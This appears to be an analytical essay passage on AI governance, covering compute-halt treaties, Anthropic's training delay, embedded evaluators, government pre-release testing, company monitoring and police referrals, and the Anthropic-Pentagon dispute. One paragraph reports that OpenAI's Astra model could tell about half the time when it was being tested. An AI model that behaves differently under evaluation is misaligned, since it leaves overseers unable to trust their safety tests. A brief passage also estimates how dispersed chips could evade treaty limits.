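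Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B create a different problem because anyone can download their weights. No treaty could recall the copies, and people who have them can adapt them with far less computing than the original training took. A halt would still prevent the release of much stronger open-weight models. But if a published model could already do most of an AI researcher's work, people could use it to find cheaper training methods in secret. Scher and colleagues concede that governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. If governments are going to halt development, this is a good reason to do so early.

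A violator could avoid large data centres by dispersing its chips. A thousand sites with 16 chips each could reach the treaty's main limit in about 17 hours if they worked together perfectly. Slow internet connections would waste much of their time, but even at a tenth of that efficiency they would need only about a week. The scheme would also require a thousand separate purchases and many people who could keep a secret, so a good chip registry would have a reasonable chance of exposing it, unless the registry missed large numbers of older chips.

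### Anthropic's delay and what it achieved

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company said the delay would last at least six weeks and may extend it. Smaller experiments continued. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

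The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the company's other research continued. The estimate also covers only one benefit of the delay. If thieves could have stolen the new model's weights, six weeks of better security might be worth more than the estimate implies.

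Outsiders have trouble checking that Anthropic delayed training. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. It accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But Anthropic alone decides when its work on security and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) is good enough to continue.

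Anthropic has also begun a voluntary waiting period of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay is longer than 14 days because several generations of models would each have to wait, but it remains modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures do not independently support its forecasts. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these figures a 60-day wait would provide only about four months.

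*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, too, paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Biologists who paused voluntarily could postpone their experiments without losing customers, but AI companies cannot.

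### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company and check whether it follows its own safety rules. They could confirm events such as Anthropic's delay, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations, including METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) states that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

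This form of verification affects a few companies whose staff know about it, and does not require evaluators to watch the public. It is also weaker than its name suggests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that neither company has provided the full access of an employee, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. ChinaTalk's participants worried about relying so heavily on METR, because a mistake or conflict of interest there could affect the oversight of several companies.

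On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that extended some of these ideas (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to make sure managers fixed any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore keep its promise of outside evaluation by hiring a lenient evaluator, at least until the signatories agree on standards.

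### American access to models before release

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary. The order allows the government access for up to 30 days and states that it does not create a licence.

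Officials soon showed that they could stop a release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this is licensing in practice. A company may not need written permission, but it has good reason to wait for approval if officials can take its product off the market.

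Testing a model before release gives the government no information about the people who will use it, so it does little harm to privacy, but it could be very unfair. In early November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally or what danger justifies a delay. The judges in the Bernstein case objected to similarly vague grounds for refusing encryption licences. Published standards and a right of appeal would address much of this without ending the tests.

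The framework also takes effect late. Before its release, a model may already be doing research inside the company, and thieves may be able to steal it. Amodei and the supporters of a halt agree that rules should apply before training begins.

### The racing objection

Many people who would like AI to slow down expect that nobody will go first. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma: a company that continues can take the lead if its rivals stop, and avoids falling behind if they don't. All of them therefore continue, even if all would prefer to slow down together. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

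The same problem exists between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in another country might catch up in a couple of years.

Supporters of a halt answer that governments should stop together and check on one another. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research immediately to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei would slow down only as much as that lead allows and protect it with chip export controls. Lifland thinks the necessary work will take many years, much longer than the lead will last.

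How well verification answers the objection depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the winner gains something. If both governments believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its creators, neither would see a gain in building it first, and each would be willing to stop once it could see that the other had. Inspections might then be enough. But a government that thought the risk was small and the military advantage large would still be tempted to cheat unless it feared punishment as well as detection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

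### The concentration of power

A halt would give governments considerable power over computing and research. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse a system for gathering chips in monitored buildings and tracking researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company could control it, one to ten people might command the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest limiting the inspectors' powers by law, sharing control among several countries and making the system open to scrutiny.

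The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that AI will change society more gradually, a halt would create the new powers without preventing a company from suddenly seizing control. Governments would also find it hard to admit that the danger had passed, since the officials who ran the system would be among those advising on when to end it.

The treaty also has weaker safeguards against governments than against companies. Its Executive Council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. Each would watch the other for cheating, but neither would have much reason to defend the privacy of the other's researchers. Other countries could face sanctions, or more forceful interference, for building their own model. The council could admit new members, but the draft would limit how many states must agree to change the rules, so that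 the council could respond quickly.

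## Monitoring the people who use AI

A treaty to halt frontier AI would mainly require monitoring chips and a few tens of thousands of researchers. Once a company releases a powerful model, hundreds of millions of people could misuse it. Most of them use it through the company's servers, where software can read whatever they type. This makes the company a chokepoint, but it is more like a telephone exchange than a supplier of rare germs, because it handles what huge numbers of ordinary people write. Users agree to the monitoring when they accept the terms of service, but it is still a form of surveillance by a business, because nobody suspects most of them of anything.

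### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's monitoring begins with software. Its *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories such as threats, along with blocklists and AI models that reason about what a user is doing. Another tool, hash-matching, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Users can also report one another.

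People then review flagged conversations, because software may pick up a worrying phrase regardless of what the writer meant. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or decide that the user has broken the rules. If the company bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reserved the last step, referral to the police, for imminent threats of serious physical harm to others. It excluded users who might harm themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

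Anthropic also refers some users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two voluntary referrals within six weeks, one about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral.

Companies check who the customer is before giving access to the most sensitive capabilities. Organisations have to apply for access to Anthropic's Mythos, for example, and since 2025 OpenAI has asked some business customers for government identification before they can use its most advanced models. These checks resemble the ones DNA suppliers make. They affect relatively few people but are hardest on independent researchers who have no well-known employer to vouch for them.

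Some figures on this monitoring are public. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. Over the same six months, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 requests for other account data and 28 emergency requests. Referrals to the police are much rarer, averaging a little over two a day according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

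Companies publish much less about errors. Some of the best figures are for classifiers that block dangerous answers but do not report anyone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that its classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance in the sample. If the increase was real, a service with 100 million ordinary requests a day would wrongly refuse another 380,000. A mistaken police visit can be frightening or dangerous, not just a nuisance like most refused answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI gave no breakdown of its 200 referrals, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those people meant any harm.

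### The Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and were exposed largely through those reports.

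In those reports, the Russian operators described posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report about one event prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The operators also ran a fake think tank whose Latin American employees apparently did not know who they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that OpenAI gave the campaign the second-highest rating on an impact scale, the first time one of its investigations had reached that level.

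The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of the articles. The operators also generated social media comments, which typically drew only single- or double-digit numbers of likes and replies.

OpenAI's account deserves some caution because the company investigated its own users and assessed the results itself. OpenAI could not confirm everything in the Russian reports, and the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely claim credit for. But some of the evidence came from outside the company. A Peruvian outlet had reported one of the school events, and according to Instagram's records, one of the supposed Western journalists was in Iran.

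The monitoring was also slow. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the Iranian campaign published articles from July 2025 to October 2026, a span of about fifteen months.

A company also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own product. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier case that began with AI-written posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on the institute's website were copies of other people's work. ChatGPT wrote none of the articles, so OpenAI might never have looked at the site without the promotional posts. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

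Propaganda teams are fairly easy to notice because they do the same kind of work for months and leave a long record. The lone attacker Joy feared might ask only a few questions that look like a student's. Exposing propaganda teams shows that company monitoring can detect organised deception, but it is weak evidence that monitoring would catch someone planning mass murder.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

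In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then attacked a school, where the victims included five pupils aged 12 or 13. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to O'Leary (2026), the software flagged the account in June 2025 and reviewers considered whether to tell the police. They banned the user but did not refer the case because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

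Employees had disagreed about the case. Some saw the messages as a sign of real violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders refused, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Staff investigators had also pushed for many more referrals than the usual 15 to 30 a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company warned that police arriving unannounced could distress a young person and their family.

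The same report describes a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded photographs of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him either, and its employees know of no violence he has committed since. Reviewers could not have known which of the two would kill, and a rule strict enough to catch the killer would have sent the police to both. That may well be the right rule when a user uploads pictures of a gun and a school map, but officers will then question some people who would never have hurt anyone.

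British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the attack "could have been prevented". This is possible but far from certain. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* notes that the attacker already had a history of mental health contacts with the police, so a referral would have told officers more about her but might not have changed what they did. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, also warns against assuming that one report would have stopped her.

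In other cases, a referral has probably helped. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report citing the German newspaper Bild, describes a 25-year-old American who told ChatGPT in detail how he meant to kidnap, rape and murder his former girlfriend. The software flagged him, an employee read the messages and OpenAI told the FBI. A court gave him eight years' probation, banned him from contacting her or owning guns, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years. Nobody can know whether he would have acted, but both the threat and the response were specific.

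### How OpenAI changed its rules

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report an account like the attacker's. Under the looser criteria, reviewers may refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. The company also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive its software should be. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that the AI minister then asked the company to re-examine a year of flagged messages, and that chief executive Sam Altman said the company had already begun.

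Referrals seem to have risen sharply. OpenAI is on course for over 800 a year, based on more than 200 a quarter, which is at least 27 times the earlier rate of 15 to 30. The two figures may not count exactly the same things, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

OpenAI tightened other rules too. In July it began alerting parents when a teenager's account broke its rules on violence, according to the Turkish technology report *ChatGPT'de şiddet ihlaline karşı OpenAI'dan ebeveynlere erken uyarı* (DonanımHaber). In October it announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, regardless of age or reason for asking. It also promised a Community Safety Report, which is due in 2027 according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

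Here a shock seems to have produced more surveillance, and the incentives resemble those Rorty described for officials. OpenAI's failure to report a killer led to seven lawsuits from victims' families, another from the province of British Columbia, and a public apology from Altman. Reporting a harmless teenager would have had few consequences for the company. However, O'Leary wrote that the company had loosened its criteria "several months ago", before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* notes that OpenAI did not answer when asked for the date. If O'Leary was right, the shooting accelerated a change that had already started.

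### Canada's Bill C-34

The law has changed more slowly than company policy. The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. It would require chatbots to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a service staffed by people. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules.

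The bill would not force companies to report users to the police. According to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Osler, they would have to publish their criteria for doing so, "if any", and count their referrals. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that the commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the police. Eby wanted one compulsory threshold for the whole country. The bill does not go that far, but it would still be a clear improvement on private rules that nobody outside the company can examine. It also does not cover private messages between people, which the European Union has spent years debating whether to scan.

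Supporters think children need the law quickly. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a Toronto paediatrician, told members of Parliament that social media and chatbots amounted to an unregulated clinical trial on children's brains, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that enforceable duties are needed because OpenAI promised changes without publishing a plan for carrying them out.

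Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a civil liberties group, argues against the bill in the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*. The government says companies do not have to search proactively for harmful content, but Neilson points out that a service cannot interrupt dangerous conversations without also examining harmless ones. He fears that companies facing fines of up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue will send doubtful cases to the police to protect themselves.

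Neilson is right that software would have to read everything, but a chatbot already processes every message to answer it. It could interrupt a conversation without storing a record or showing the conversation to anyone. The intrusion is greater when a company records that a conversation was flagged, passes the conversation to an employee or calls the police. Lawmakers could answer much of Neilson's objection by limiting those steps.

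The bill would also expand identity checks. Large social media services would have to exclude users under 16 unless the commission exempted them. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts that most adults would pass based on their search and posting history, while anyone who seems close to 16 would have to show photo ID or have their face scanned. On 5 December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year. In June, officials expected that the bill could take a year to pass and that setting up the regulator could take another 18 months, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*.

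### Wrong flags and unasked questions

There are far more troubled conversations than referrals. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. No team of reviewers could consider so many cases carefully, so software has to make most of the decisions.

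Human reviewers can also wrongly clear a dangerous user. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's software flagged a man's account over "mass casualty weapons", and that the company suspended the account but restored it after a person reviewed it. The woman he was harassing later complained to the company herself, and police arrested him in January 2026 over bomb threats and an assault. If the allegations are true, the reviewer was wrong to overrule the software.

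People who know that a company may report them may stop asking some questions. A novelist might avoid describing a murder, and someone with violent thoughts might not mention them to the one listener who seemed safe. That loss is serious because someone who is talking about violence can still be talked out of it. OpenAI's new limits on discussing past attacks also affect historians, journalists and teachers who have done nothing suspicious. Unasked questions are hard to count, so a company or legislature can easily overlook the harm when weighing it against a shooting.

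### Stored conversations and the sale of Character.AI

A company has to keep records to recognise a returning offender or answer an appeal. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep rule-breaking conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. Anyone with the legal power to demand records kept for safety can also obtain them. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a judge ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, although none of those users was a party to the case.

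A company may also sell the records. Character.AI lets people talk to invented companions, and many users confide in them as they would in a friend or lover. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. American bankruptcy law generally treats customer data as property that a failed company can sell to pay its creditors, though customers have some protection if the company's privacy policy ruled out such a sale. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the opposition to the sale.

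In early December a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, which a court still has to approve. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the service will continue and that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not go to the buyer. Adults' data will go to the buyer, so people who confided in one company may soon have to trust another they did not choose. Deleting old conversations would keep them from the buyer, but it would also destroy evidence of misuse and make banned users harder to recognise.

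### Privacy-preserving analysis

A company can learn how people use its model without having employees read individual conversations. Anthropic described one method in *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024):

1. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries together.
3. The model writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups that contain too few people.
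4. Another check removes any description that might still identify somebody.

Analysts then see that many people asked for help with, say, job applications, but not who those people were. Anthropic has used the method to find networks of accounts producing spam, and cases where its classifiers flagged harmless requests or missed harmful ones.

The safeguard that protects individuals also limits what the method can find. If the system discards every group with fewer than 1,000 people, it will hide one person planning a massacre just as it hides one person with an embarrassing illness. To stop the attacker, somebody has to trace the pattern back to an account, which removes the privacy protection. The company also still holds the original conversations, which a court can demand or a thief can steal. Cryptography helps less here than with DNA orders, because a chatbot normally has to read a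 question to answer it.

Privacy-preserving analysis is a good way to study common problems and improve classifiers, but it cannot replace monitoring individuals for rare and extreme dangers.

### Models that people run themselves

Developers cannot monitor a model this way when someone downloads it and runs it on their own computer. The conversations don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer has no records to search and no account to close. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but cannot see whether the model still refuses them afterward. If someone runs the model on a computer rented from a cloud company, that company may know who the customer is but not what they ask the model.

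The best downloadable models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so monitoring can still matter for the newest capabilities. It will also catch careless people, as it caught the Russians who used ChatGPT to write their office reports. But once downloadable models gain a particular dangerous ability, people will be able to use it without being monitored. Most ordinary people will probably keep using the convenient commercial services, so companies could end up monitoring nearly everyone except those with the strongest reason to avoid it.

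This weakens the case for long retention and broad reporting more than the case for identity checks for access to new capabilities. Those checks can give people a few months to fix software flaws or prepare other defences.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI can also be used for surveillance. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT had refused. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports that pointed to a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI learned of this only by monitoring the user.

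The American government was also a customer. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude, the company's AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond the law and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of military work.

Amodei argued in February that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole population. The cost of employing analysts used to limit such work, and would have limited anything like Bostrom's freedom tag. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

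The government had a serious argument. Voters elect the President and Congress, not Anthropic, to decide how the armed forces should act. Officials said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that they had no interest in it. If every supplier could add its own conditions, commanders might have to consult a company's lawyers during an operation. The maker of an AI model, unlike the maker of a rifle, can also keep changing its product after delivery, so a company that disapproved of a mission could, in principle, alter or withdraw the model while soldiers were relying on it.

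This is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on control over the models it uses, or to buy from somebody else. It is a weaker reason for the designation, which also pressures other companies that might want to refuse. The promise to obey the law also doesn't address Amodei's point about what the law allows. The NSA's lawyers considered bulk collection of telephone records legal for years before a court disagreed. But a contract is a poor substitute for legislation, because it binds only one supplier and the public may never see its terms.

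The courts have split over the dispute. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The two decisions are compatible, because a government may have a genuine security concern and still punish a critic unlawfully.

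On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. The majority was worried about much the same power that lets a company enforce its rules against everyone else. A developer that gave up this power could no longer stop a propaganda team or a government from using the model as it liked.
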